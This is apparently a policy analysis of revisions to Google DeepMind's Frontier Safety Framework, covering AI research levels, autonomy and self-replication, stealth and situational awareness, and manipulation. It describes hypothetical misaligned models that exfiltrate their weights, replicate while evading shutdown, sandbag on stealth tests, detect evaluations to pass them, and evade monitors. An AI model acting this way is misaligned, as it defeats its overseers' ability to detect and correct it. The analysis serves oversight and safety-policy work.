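The row about the small lab reflects a clause that DeepMind removed in version 2.0. In 2024, a model also qualified if it could "comparably accelerate other AI research groups". A model that only matches the expertise of a leading lab's staff may help that lab little, but it could help a weaker group a great deal. The weaker group might be the most worrying user, because DeepMind said at the time that it feared malicious actors would use such a model to develop powerful AI of their own.

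### One team or every team

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind explained the automation level by saying it could result in "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 24 months. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would stop this long before then. DeepMind hasn't used the phrase since, but it still warns that someone with enough computing power could use a model at this level to reach much more powerful abilities "in a short amount of time".

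Versions 1.0 and 2.0 both required a model to automate the entire research pipeline, from ideas through experiments to a trained model. Version 3.0 requires it to automate "the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities. "Any" is ambiguous here, since it could mean every such team or at least one.

Suppose Google has 40 such teams, and a model can do all the work of the team that filters training data but none of the other teams' work. The model has reached the level if "any team" means at least one team, but it is far from reaching it if the phrase means every team.

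| Work the model can fully automate, at a cost similar to people's | 1.0 and 2.0 (whole pipeline) | 3.0, at least one team | 3.0, every team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 team out of 40 | not reached | reached | not reached |
| 39 teams out of 40 | not reached | reached | not reached |
| All 40, but people still decide priorities between teams | probably not reached | reached | reached |
| All 40, including the decisions between teams | reached in 2.0, not in 1.0 | reached | reached |

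In the last row, the model meets every requirement of the version 1.0 level except price, because it costs as much as people do and the level requires it to cost "a fraction" as much.

The every-team reading is more natural in a sentence that begins with "can". It also fits the rest of DeepMind's text better, since a stolen model that could replace only a data-filtering team wouldn't let the thief get far ahead of everyone else, and it wouldn't warrant security level 4. This reading sets the bar slightly lower than version 2.0 did, because a model could replace each team while people still coordinated them. The one-team reading sets it far lower. DeepMind could remove the ambiguity by writing "every team" or "at least one team".

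The every-team reading also has a weakness, because a single team that isn't automated would keep the automation level from being reached. If 39 of 40 teams were automated, AI research would almost certainly be much faster, so the acceleration level should already apply, but its security recommendation is lower.

Another difficulty is that Google decides which teams it has. Suppose a model automates 30 of 40 teams, and the company moves those people to the ten teams that remain. An evaluator who checks the model against the current list of teams would find that it can't automate any of them, so it would fall short on both readings despite having automated three quarters of the original work. Such reorganisations do happen. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the lab no longer keeps separate teams for specialised projects such as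 protein folding and nuclear fusion, and relies on one general-purpose algorithm instead. Those teams worked on science rather than on improving AI, but a list of capability teams could change just as quickly. Fixing the list at a certain date would solve this.

The cost condition has changed as much as the scope. Suppose a project would cost $10 million in labour without AI, people with AI tools can do it for $6 million, and a new model can do it alone for $5 million. The model probably qualifies under version 1.0, which requires it to cost a fraction of human labour, because it costs half as much. It also qualifies under version 2.0, because it is cheaper than people with AI tools. If better tools cut the assisted team's cost to $3 million the following year, the same model at the same price would no longer qualify under version 2.0. The version 2.0 condition gets harder to meet as AI tools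 improve, including DeepMind's own.

Version 3.0 doesn't specify whose costs the model's should be comparable with. The obvious comparison is with the Google team it would replace, which presumably already uses AI tools, so the baseline probably still moves. The new phrase "all-inclusive", by contrast, makes the test easier to pass. AI researchers use a great deal of computing power for experiments, and an all-inclusive total would normally count it. For example, a team might cost $5 million in salaries and $45 million in experiments. A model that replaced the team using $10 million of computing, and ran the same experiments, would cost twice as much as the salaries. But the totals, $55 million and $50 million, differ by only 10%, which most people would call approximately comparable, so the model would pass the current test despite badly failing the 2024 one.

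Version 3.0 also changed the wording of the acceleration level to "has been used" but kept "can" in the automation level. A newly trained model could therefore reach the automation level, which is supposed to be the higher of the two, before the acceleration level. This probably wouldn't cause trouble in practice, because a safety case for full automation would also have to cover the lesser danger of acceleration.

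### Why the levels moved out of misuse

In the first two versions, DeepMind treated AI research as a category of misuse. It feared that someone outside Google would get hold of a model that was good at AI research, use it to build a more powerful one, and do harm with the result. Its safeguards therefore had to protect the weights and control what customers could do with the model.

That approach did not cover Google's own laboratories, because misuse in the framework means harm done by threat actors. It left out the case where a company hands its research over to a model and no longer understands what the model is doing. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind gave the research levels their own section and listed wider dangers. A model that reaches these levels may be better at undermining human control, and its developer may be tempted to use it more widely, which increases the risk. Misuse by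 outsiders remains one of the dangers. Version 3.1, which merged the domain with misalignment, also mentions "structural risks", a term that usually refers to harm from the way a technology changes society rather than from one person's bad intentions.

The safeguards changed to match. For weapons or cyberattacks, DeepMind mentions closing abusive accounts and verifying users, which would do nothing about an AI agent working inside the company. For AI research, it lists limiting what the model can act on, monitoring it and escalating problems, auditing, and training it to have the right aims. In the safety case, DeepMind may also consider the model's tendencies, such as any history of misaligned behaviour.

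The second-highest grade on DeepMind's 2024 scale of deployment safeguards already included automated monitoring and logging of large internal deployments. But no capability level required that grade, and under version 2.0 a model that stayed inside Google never needed a safety case. For these two levels, adding internal deployment in version 3.0 clearly made safeguards apply earlier, regardless of how the levels' definitions changed.

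The switch from "large scale" internal use in version 3.0 to "high-risk" use in version 3.1 removes the review requirement for some deployments and adds it for others. If 20,000 employees use a model to summarise documents, the deployment is large but probably not high-risk, so it no longer needs a review. If three agents rebuild the company's security infrastructure, the deployment is small but now needs one. Risk is the better criterion, although assessing it takes more judgement than counting users.

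In both versions, the condition on deployment safeguards applies to external deployment and to the covered kinds of internal deployment, but "not further development". This exemption is hard to apply to research agents, because an agent that runs training experiments for the next Gemini is both in use and helping to develop its successor. Version 3.0 could be read as either exempting this use or covering it. Version 3.1 is clearer, because its glossary names the automation of AI research as an example of high-risk internal deployment. The exemption then covers only further work on the model itself, such as another round of training.

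### Google's own records as evidence

DeepMind expects that no one else will put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it lets evaluators use Google's own records of its research progress as well as tests. These records could include how long experiments take, how much work agents finish without help, and how quickly training becomes more efficient.

This is the most relevant evidence possible for a level that depends on past use, but the assumption behind it is weaker than it looks. It may hold for the leading companies but fail for a small group that relies on AI much more because it has few researchers. Google also has to notice the effect, and researchers who have used AI tools for two years may not have a clear sense of how fast they would work without them.

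The records are private, however, so an outsider can't repeat the measurement as they could a benchmark. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI review, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". This criticism applies most to the research levels, because their definition has no figure, their baseline has no date and the company holds the data. Google also has mixed incentives, because finding that AI has substantially accelerated its research would oblige it to write a safety case, but saying so in an interview would impress investors and recruits.

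### Gemini's results

In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind covers AI research in a chapter on loss of control, with one assessment against the capability levels and another that it calls holistic. The holistic assessment's two main findings are that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some components of the work "but humans remain involved".

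Together these findings put Argon below both levels. Without significant end-to-end acceleration, the model can't have substantially accelerated AI progress. If people are still involved throughout, it hasn't automated the pipeline, and it doesn't meet the every-team reading of version 3.0 either. Under the one-team reading, however, a model could have reached the automation level and still fit the same finding, because "some components" could include all the work of one small team. DeepMind evidently doesn't read its definition that way, since it would then have to rule this out team by team.

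A model can automate parts of AI research without speeding up the whole by much. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the time on a research project, and a model makes that part ten times faster. The project then takes 60% + 4% = 64% as long, so it runs 1.56 times faster. If the same holds for all algorithmic research and *a* is 0.44, total AI progress runs only about 1.25 times faster. Even if the model wrote code instantly, total progress would run less than 1.3 times faster, because people would still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

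By the same arithmetic, a doubling would require algorithmic research to run about 3.3 times faster if *a* is 0.44. The parts that AI can't speed up could then make up at most 30% of the time a project takes now, even if everything else were instant.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, gave a more dramatic account in November. According to Faisal, he said on DeepMind's podcast that AI agents now control a share of the lab's computing budget, decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model and carry them out. The lab keeps the agents' reasoning visible to people but hasn't disclosed the size of the agents' share. Kavukcuoglu also said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, is still far away. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports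 that he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster release schedule. In that account, the term more loosely means AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors.

The October report's finding of no significant acceleration may be consistent with an executive's view that AI has sped up progress. The agents that run experiments may be newer than the evidence behind the report. Release dates also depend on marketing and on how much testing a company does, so a faster schedule doesn't prove faster research. And "a major factor" could describe a wide range of speedups. If AI supplies a share *s* of the current pace of progress, the lab is working 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as it would without AI. That is 1.33 times as fast if the share is a quarter, 1.5 times if it is a third and twice as fast if it is half. Someone could fairly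 call any of these shares a major factor, but only the last would meet the example in version 2.0.

Still, by Kavukcuoglu's account, Google has used AI to accelerate AI development, which meets the first half of the definition. The second half requires progress to have accelerated "substantially" from "historical rates", which is hard to judge because DeepMind removed the numbers from both terms. Google should be able to answer this with data it already collects. If it published the current pace of progress next to the pace in 2020 to 2024, readers could judge for themselves.

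### Evidence from outside Google

Independent evidence from 2026 suggests fast progress but not yet full automation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, concludes that it can't, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. This agrees with DeepMind's verdict on the automation level but doesn't settle the acceleration level, because AI can greatly speed up research while people are still indispensable.

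Ordinary tests may not give much warning as models get closer to the levels. In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from their evaluations that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and "getting harder to measure". If tests can no longer distinguish between strong models, DeepMind will have to rely even more on its internal records to judge when a model is approaching either level. METR's evidence also comes from public models, whereas a lab can use a new model for its own research months before releasing it.

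## Autonomy, self-replication and resistance to human control

The levels for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research mostly concern what people might do with a model. Google DeepMind has also set levels for models that could act without people or escape their control. In 2024 it had one for models that could earn money and run copies of themselves. In February 2025 it dropped that level and added two for models that could get around their overseers. Since April 2026 it has had one tracked level in this area, which triggers a lighter process than a critical level does.

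### A model that pays its own rent

In version 1.0, a model reached Google DeepMind's autonomy level if it could expand "its effective capacity in the world" by acquiring resources without help and using them to run copies of itself on hardware it rented. The model would have to find an income, open accounts, install itself and keep the copies working. DeepMind thought such a model could do many kinds of harm because it was so adaptable, and on a growing scale because it would not run short of resources. The harm might be especially hard to contain if "well-equipped bad actors" supported the model.

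Whether such a model spreads depends on its income, its costs and how quickly people shut it down. Suppose each copy costs $50 a day to run and starting another costs $100. If a copy earns $60 a day, it can pay for a new one in ten days, so the number of copies doubles every ten days. If hosting companies shut down a share *q* of the copies in each ten-day period, the number is multiplied by 2(1 − *q*) instead. The table starts with 100 copies.

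| Daily income per copy | Shut down every ten days | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | none | 51,200 |
| $60 | 40% | about 516 |
| $60 | 50% | 100 |
| $60 | 60% | about 13 |
| $50 | none | 100 |

In the last row, the model earns enough to survive but not to expand, so it would fall short of the 2024 level. The other rows show that hiding matters as much as earning, because a model that hosting companies rarely notice can spread on a small profit, while one they notice quickly will die out even though it makes money.

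DeepMind put the autonomy level under misuse, but the definition doesn't mention a user. A model would meet it whether it acted on its own initiative or worked for a criminal. Version 1.0 had no section on misalignment, though DeepMind listed misaligned AI as a possible addition and expected it to require new evaluations and controls.

### Why DeepMind removed the level

DeepMind had aimed to have version 1.0 fully in place by early 2025, but it removed the autonomy level in version 2.0, published that February.

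Google DeepMind explained the removal in a footnote. It wrote that the new misalignment section covered "most of the advanced risk", and that its threat models for misuse suggested "no heightened deployment mitigations would be necessary" and that RAND security level 2 would be adequate.

DeepMind didn't publish those threat models, but its view of misuse is plausible. A criminal who wants a hundred copies of a model can rent servers and install an openly available one, so a model that handles the rentals only saves some work. Such requests would also be hard to filter, because companies rent servers and set up software every day. Most of the harm would come from what the copies do, such as fraud or break-ins, and other levels might cover that.

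That last point was stronger in February 2025 than it is now, because a replicating agent that funded itself by attacking badly defended firms could then have reached the automated-attack level, which DeepMind deleted that September. The argument is also weaker at large scale. One person can look after a hundred copies, but probably not 50,000, and DeepMind's worry in 2024 was about activity that could grow without such limits.

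The remark about security is a weak reason for deleting the autonomy level, because DeepMind also recommended security level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks and kept levels for both. It raised those two recommendations to 2+ in 2026, when autonomy no longer had a level.

Security matters for replication too, because a model must obtain its own weights before it can run elsewhere. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind noted that security also protects against "the model exfiltrating itself", meaning copying its own weights out of the company. The remark is in the section on AI research, where the recommended security starts at level 3. If a model could run copies of itself but was mediocre at AI research, DeepMind would not recommend any security level because of that ability.

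### Two levels for evading overseers

The misalignment section of version 2.0 dealt with "deceptive alignment", which DeepMind defined as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. DeepMind gave no opinion on how likely this was. It based the section's two levels on a pair of abilities that a model would need:

- Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the model's own deployment, such as whether anyone reviews its work.
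- Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight.

A model reaches instrumental reasoning level 1, which this report calls the oversight level, if these abilities are strong enough that, without extra safeguards, DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches level 2, the monitoring level, if DeepMind can't detect or rule this out even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including any scratchpad where the model writes out its reasoning.

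| | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the oversight level | critical | critical, "illustrative only" | tracked, under a new name |
| Situational awareness | "work out and use" details | "work out and use" details | "discover and use" details |
| Response at the oversight level | automated monitoring in high-stakes deployments | monitoring "may be applied" in high-stakes internal deployments | periodic risk assessments, with more safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
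| Response at the monitoring level | "future work" | "future work" | no such level |

The definition of the oversight level includes the words "cannot rule out", so a model reaches that level unless evaluators can show that it is harmless in this respect. A model reaches a weapons level only if evaluators find that it provides uplift. DeepMind is similarly cautious about doubtful test results for misuse, but for the oversight level the caution is part of the definition.

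The level therefore depends on what the evaluators know as well as on the model. Under a literal reading, a company that had run no tests would have to count every model as having reached the level. Better tests could move a model back below it, even if neither the model nor the definition changed. DeepMind also doesn't say how sure it has to be, so it is unclear whether its experts would consider a 1% chance that a model could undermine human control low enough to rule that out.

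Version 2.0 also outlined two ways a developer could argue that such a model was safe. The first was to show that the model wasn't capable of substantially undermining control. If that failed, the developer could show that an automated monitor would catch the model, and check the monitor with "control evaluations", in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. A model reached the monitoring level once neither argument worked. DeepMind wanted the safety argument to hold "even if the model were trying" to undermine control, so the developer couldn't rely on the model's good character.

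How much a monitor helps depends on what people do with its alerts. Suppose it catches 95% of attempts. If staff withdraw the model after the first alert, the model can succeed only if the monitor misses its first attempt, which has a 5% chance. If nobody acts on the alerts and the model tries 20 times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### From critical to illustrative to tracked

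In version 3.0, DeepMind kept both definitions but weakened almost all of the surrounding text. In February 2025 it had called automated monitoring of a model's reasoning "an effective mitigation", but in September it called this "one possible mitigation". DeepMind also dropped its sketch of the two safety arguments, and it left misalignment out of its list of identified risk domains because its approach to misalignment was exploratory.

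Flynn and colleagues wrote that this version expanded the framework to address misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. However, the addition was a set of protocols for the AI research levels, such as the safety case before large-scale internal use. They also described the older levels as warnings of when a model "starts to think deceptively", but those levels are defined by ability, and a model could reach either one without ever doing so.

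In the footnote, DeepMind justified removing the autonomy level by saying that the misalignment section would cover most of the risk, but seven months later it removed that section's safeguard requirements. From 22 September 2025 to 17 April 2026, a model that could earn money, copy itself and evade its overseers would not have triggered any required safeguards for those abilities unless it also reached another critical level.

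In version 3.1, Google DeepMind partly filled this gap by turning the oversight level into the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" tracked level, with almost the same wording. "Discover" is slightly broader than "work out", because it also covers a model that finds a description of its deployment in a file. Once a model reaches the level, DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including from high-risk internal use. If it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning).

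This is firmer than version 3.0, which required nothing, but weaker than version 2.0. In version 2.0, DeepMind planned to respond with monitoring to any model that reached the oversight level, whereas monitoring is now an example of what it would add if an assessment found it necessary. DeepMind's aim of informing governments about dangerous models also covered this level in version 2.0, but that aim doesn't extend to tracked levels.

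The demotion is also hard to reconcile with DeepMind's definition of tracked levels, which covers harm that is significant but not severe. In 2025, DeepMind used the same words about undermining human control to describe a level where the harm could be severe, and the ability hasn't become less dangerous since then. DeepMind's explanation is that misalignment risks "may begin to arise" at the tracked level and may reach a severe scale at the AI research levels.

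DeepMind merged misalignment and AI research into one domain, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* suggests that it did so because the two risks have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. The risks do overlap, since a model that does AI research will help to build its successors and could influence them. Rijo describes the new tier as sitting below Google's "misalignment red lines", but strictly speaking there are none, because the critical levels above the tier are defined by how good a model is at AI research or how much it has already sped that research up.

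Under version 3.1, a hypothetical model that is brilliant at AI research but cannot tell whether it is being monitored needs a safety case before Google lets it help build internal security infrastructure. A model that is mediocre at AI research but can evade all of DeepMind's monitors does not need one. Under version 2.0, the second model would have been at the monitoring level, for which DeepMind had no mitigation yet.

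The framework still covers models that can evade close monitoring, even though DeepMind deleted the monitoring level, because any such model can also evade basic oversight and so reaches the tracked level. However, the framework now treats barely stealthy and extremely stealthy models alike. DeepMind can still refuse to deploy an extremely stealthy model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, but it no longer has to assess that risk because a model has reached a higher threshold.

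### Judging a model's character

In version 2.0, DeepMind wanted arguments that would hold whatever the model was trying to do. At the tracked level, it may now accept a model because it judges the model's inclinations harmless. Evidence about inclinations is useful, but it is least reliable for the models that reach this level, because a model that understands its situation may notice that it is being tested and adjust its behavior.

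Suppose that one model in 20 has dangerous inclinations. A harmless model passes a behaviour test 99% of the time. A dangerous model that can't recognise tests passes 10% of the time, and one that can recognise them passes 95% of the time. The chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed is

(0.05 × *p*) / (0.05 × *p* + 0.95 × 0.99)

where *p* is the dangerous model's pass rate. With *p* = 0.10 the chance falls from 5% to about 0.5%. With *p* = 0.95 it falls only to about 4.8%, so the test has told the evaluators almost nothing. DeepMind could improve on this by using evidence that a model can't easily fake, such as records of real use in which it had no reason to suspect a test.

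### Which version catches which model

Four hypothetical models can show how far the misalignment section replaced the autonomy level. All four are poor at AI research, weapons and major cyberattacks, so no other level applies.

- The obedient model has no aims of its own. A criminal has stolen it, removed its refusals and told it to earn money and multiply. It can do both, but it isn't good at hiding.
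- The hidden model is very good at evading oversight but can't earn money.
- The complete model is misaligned and can earn money, copy itself and hide.
- The clumsy model is misaligned and can earn money and copy itself, but any competent overseer would notice.

| Model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | autonomy level | none | none | none |
| Hidden | none | oversight or monitoring level | the same levels, without consequences | tracked level |
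| Complete | autonomy level | oversight or monitoring level | the same levels, without consequences | tracked level |
| Clumsy | autonomy level | none | none | none |

The replacement worked for the complete model until September 2025, at least on paper. It also covered the hidden model, which version 1.0 missed. This was an improvement because a model inside a company can do a lot of damage without earning any money, for example by quietly weakening the safeguards it works on.

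DeepMind dismissed the case of the obedient model in its footnote. If such a model were also good at hiding, it would reach the oversight level in version 2.0 and the tracked level in version 3.1, because both levels depend on ability regardless of motive. Reaching these levels wouldn't help much, since DeepMind can't monitor a stolen copy. Under version 3.1, DeepMind could also have accepted the model before the theft because it was in fact well behaved.

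The removal of the clumsy model's problem, which DeepMind's footnote doesn't mention, is harder to defend. The definition of stealth refers to "basic oversight mechanisms", and inside Google those mechanisms would probably stop this model. But if someone stole the weights or Google published them, the model would run without oversight, and its clumsiness would help only hosting companies and the police to catch it. By the earlier calculation, it would still spread if they shut down fewer than half of its copies every ten days.

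### What replication tests have measured

DeepMind tested for these abilities before it had a framework. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at the company reported testing Gemini 1.0 models on "self-proliferation" tasks, such as setting up an email account or a digital wallet and installing a language model on a new server. Because a pass or fail reveals little about a weak model, they also recorded intermediate milestones and measured how much expert help a model needed.

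The researchers measured this help in bits. An expert who chooses the best of eight next steps proposed by the model supplies at most three bits of information, because 2³ = 8, and ten such choices supply at most 30 bits. The fewer bits a model needs, the closer it is to doing the task alone. The models tested are now long out of date. Across all the tests, which also covered areas such as cyber security and persuasion, the researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but some early warning signs.

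In April 2025 the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a larger set of tests with 20 families of tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, copying a model to new computers, and keeping it running there. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at a task in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine of them on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud servers, but they struggled with the identity checks that financial services use and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating itself at that time.

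In its later trends report, the institute found that success rates on its replication tests rose from roughly 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Those rates are for separate tasks, so they don't give the chance of doing the whole job. If a model has a 60% chance of succeeding at each of the four abilities and gets one try at each, it succeeds at all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). With three tries at each, its chance of succeeding at least once on a given ability is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and its chance of succeeding at all four is about 77%. The chance of doing the whole job therefore depends heavily on whether a failure gets the model detected or only delays it by an hour.

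A model has trouble passing identity checks because it has no passport, but a criminal can open a bank account and leave the rest to the model. Replication is therefore probably easier with a human accomplice than without one, yet DeepMind decided that the assisted kind, which its footnote covers, needed no heightened safeguards. Strictly, assisted replication wouldn't have reached the 2024 level either, because that level required a model to acquire its resources autonomously.

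All these results come from controlled tests, and most are more than a year old. Newer models are much better at long tasks in general, so a low score from early 2025 is not evidence that current models would fail.

### What stealth tests have measured

In 2025, Phuong and another group of colleagues at DeepMind published tests for the abilities that the oversight level covers. Five of the tests measure whether a model can reason about oversight and get around it. The other eleven measure what it can find out about itself, its surroundings and its deployment, and whether it can use that knowledge. They ran the tests on the leading models of the time and found no concerning level of either ability.

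The researchers then used the results in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, so a model that fails these tests almost certainly can't do it. But a model that passes may still be unable to do such harm, because a real company has more defences than a test does.

That makes the tests a good match for the words "cannot rule out", because a model's failure gives DeepMind a reason to rule the danger out, and DeepMind loses that reason once a model passes. The safety case still needs the tests to be easier than real sabotage and the model to have done its best. A model that failed on purpose would already have the abilities in question. Evaluators can look for this by comparing its scores with its performance on equally difficult tasks unrelated to oversight, though slight, consistent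 underperformance would be hard to spot.

Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 4 Argon against the tracked level in the loss-of-control chapter of its October 2026 report. This assessment is about four pages long, twice the length of the one against the critical levels for AI research. An eleven-page "holistic" assessment of loss-of-control risk follows, including three pages on its key assumptions. DeepMind has to write this kind of assessment periodically once a model reaches the tracked level, so its inclusion may mean that DeepMind considers Argon to be at or near that level. DeepMind could also have written it as a precaution.

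The chapter then turns to alignment, with a part on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means meeting a task's literal requirements while defeating its purpose. These tests measure what a model tends to do, which is evidence DeepMind needs if it wants to accept a model based on its inclinations. Earlier in the report, a part on "AI control" covers monitoring and prevention, the safeguard that DeepMind proposed for the oversight level in 2025. None of the headings for the capability-level assessments mentions replication, so if DeepMind still tests for it, the results are part of another assessment.

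### Is stealth the better early sign?

DeepMind had good reasons to prefer stealth to replication as a warning sign. A model inside a company has to evade its overseers before it can do anything else, including copying itself elsewhere. Testing for stealth also covers harm a model could do without leaving the company, such as sabotaging safety research. Replication mostly requires ordinary skills such as running software and handling money. As models get better at these, nearly every new one may come close to the autonomy level, which would then do little to help a company identify the models to worry about.

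But stealth is much harder to measure. Two teams who ran the same experiment to see whether a model can pay its rent for a month would probably agree on the result, because they could observe it. They couldn't observe in the same way whether a model could "significantly" undermine human control. The GovAI reviewer calls the tracked level's definition "notably vague" and says it isn't clear which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached it. The reviewer also considers this arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

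The complaint about evaluations is only partly fair. DeepMind's published stealth tests are an obvious candidate for evaluating the tracked level, and version 3.1 links to the paper about them, but only in a footnote on safety cases. The framework doesn't commit DeepMind to using those tests for that level or specify how many a model would have to pass.

Stealth matters more in deciding how closely a company should watch a model it runs itself, while replication matters more in judging how bad it would be to lose the weights. A model that can sustain itself would be hard to recall, whether it spreads on its own or for a criminal. Its ability to replicate should therefore affect how well a company guards the weights and whether it publishes them. The framework lets DeepMind release weights openly without first finding out whether the model could keep itself running.

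DeepMind could run replication tests before any open release and report the results, much as the AI Security Institute has done, without adding a new critical level. For the tracked level, it could list the tests it uses and the scores at which it would no longer rule the danger out. A fixed list would go out of date as models improved, and a developer might start to train for it, even unintentionally. DeepMind could limit both problems by keeping some tests private and publishing a dated list whenever it changed the others, so outsiders could at least see when the standard had changed.

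## Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the only misuse domain Google DeepMind has added since 2024 that did not build on an earlier level. Its single level first appeared in version 3.0, and DeepMind kept the wording in version 3.1. A model reaches the level if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations and severe harm would reasonably follow.

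*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion, which influences people through facts and reasons they can weigh, from manipulation, which gets around their ability to reason. For example, a chatbot that explains the risks of a fund is using rational persuasion, but inventing a deadline to hurry the customer would be manipulation.

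### Two versions without a level

Google DeepMind was already studying persuasion when it wrote version 1.0. Phuong and colleagues had included it in their tests of Gemini 1.0 in March 2024, and a team that included Akbulut published a classification of the harms of persuasive AI the same year. But DeepMind's first levels, published in May 2024, covered only autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment but still had no level for the use of models to manipulate people.

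DeepMind thought persuasion worth testing, yet no result of those tests could have triggered a safeguard under the framework. One defence of this gap is that persuasion matters less than the other risks, because propaganda and fraud are old and cheap, people are hard to talk out of beliefs they care about, and a persuasive chatbot can't kill thousands of people in a week as a pathogen could. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasiveness from the risk categories for which it evaluates new models, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). This change fits that view, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

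The reply supports a high threshold more than it supports having none. If persuasion rarely does severe harm, few models would reach a level that requires severe harm, and the company would have to do little beyond the tests it was already running.

### What each condition excludes

| Condition in the definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "manipulative capabilities" | Influence through honest argument |
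| "systematically" | Lucky successes, or success only with unusually suggestible people |
| "substantially" | Small shifts |
| "beliefs and behavior" | Changed opinions that nobody acts on |
| "identified high stakes contexts" | Any context that DeepMind hasn't identified |
| "over the course of interactions with the model" | Posts, articles and videos that people see elsewhere |
| "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm that is small in total, or that would happen without generative AI |

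The condition about interactions probably excludes the most cases. If someone uses a model to write a million fake posts, the readers never talk to the model, so their changed opinions don't count. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) confirms this reading, describing the level as covering "direct human-AI interactions". A bot that argues with people on a social network would presumably count, even if they don't know it is a bot.

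DeepMind also classes the level as misuse, which means a threat actor has to be involved. A companion app might slowly isolate its users from their friends because its developer trained it to maximise time spent chatting. This case fits the misuse domain badly because nobody set out to harm the users.

The framework doesn't list the "identified" contexts. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind focused on high-risk areas where its experts judged severe harm "least remote", and its published studies cover public policy, finance and health. Akbulut and colleagues name mental health, companionship and romance as other contexts that may matter. Adding one of them would make the level easier to reach without changing its definition, as a new reference scenario would for weapons.

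The final condition covers only the outcomes of manipulation. DeepMind's researchers also recognise "process harm", the wrong done to a person's autonomy even when the manipulation fails, but the company leaves it out of the framework. The outcomes DeepMind considers include economic, physical and psychological harm, and damage to democracy. Without a cut-off for "severe", the condition is harder to apply to manipulation than to weapons, because lost savings and a distorted election cannot be measured in the same unit.

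### A mass campaign and an intense deception

In the first of two invented cases, a political group has a chatbot talk to 10 million voters and moves support for a candidate by an average of one point on a 100-point scale. In the second, a fraudster uses a chatbot to befriend lonely people, and 200 of them hand over $50,000 each.

The mass campaign fails either the "systematic" or the "substantial" condition, depending on how its average effect is spread across voters. If every voter moves by one point, the effect is systematic but not substantial. If one voter in 100 switches from one candidate to the other, the effect on that voter is substantial, but a method that fails on the other 99 is hardly systematic. Yet 100,000 voters switching sides would change the gap between two candidates by 200,000 votes, which could decide a close national election.

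DeepMind could avoid this result by applying "substantially" to the whole electorate and counting the changed outcome. The wording allows this reading, but beliefs belong to individuals, and DeepMind's tests count how many people change their minds.

The fraud changes its victims' beliefs and behaviour. Whether it does so systematically depends on how many people the chatbot approached, since 200 successes out of 250 would be much stronger evidence than 200 out of 100,000. But the total loss is $10 million, a hundredth of the $1 billion of property damage in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, so the harm is probably not severe enough for the model to reach the critical capability level.

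Strongly manipulating a few people could still cause severe harm if those people have enough power. For example, a chatbot could persuade ten electrical grid engineers to disable safety systems. But DeepMind would first have to identify manipulation of such staff as a high-stakes context, and none of its three published domains covers it.

The definition best fits a model that has a large effect on many people. For example, a bot that contacted a million people and talked a third of them into losing $5,000 each would cause about $1.7 billion in damage and meet every condition.

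### An "exploratory" level with consequences

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind called the manipulation level "exploratory" because research on severe harm from manipulation was at an early stage, and warned that it might change the level substantially. It also used the word for misalignment, but attached no consequences to the misalignment levels. The manipulation level came with a recommended security level and the same safety-case requirement as weapons and cyberattacks.

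The label is therefore a warning about the definition and doesn't weaken the safeguards. Google DeepMind kept both the label and the definition in version 3.1, three weeks after publishing studies with more than 10,000 participants.

DeepMind doesn't recommend security stronger than level 2+ (level 2 in version 3.0). It argues that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse, so the benefit of expensive protection for the weights wouldn't justify slowing innovation.

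The argument about speed works for a gradual decline in public trust, because governments and platforms would have time to respond, but it works less well for an election, where voters can't easily undo the result once they notice the manipulation. Slow harm can also go unnoticed for longer. The argument about social defences is weak in a similar way, because journalists and fact-checkers can examine a false article, but the level concerns conversations, which may be private and different for every person. If someone steals the weights, Google can't switch the model off when the harm appears.

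### How DeepMind measures manipulation

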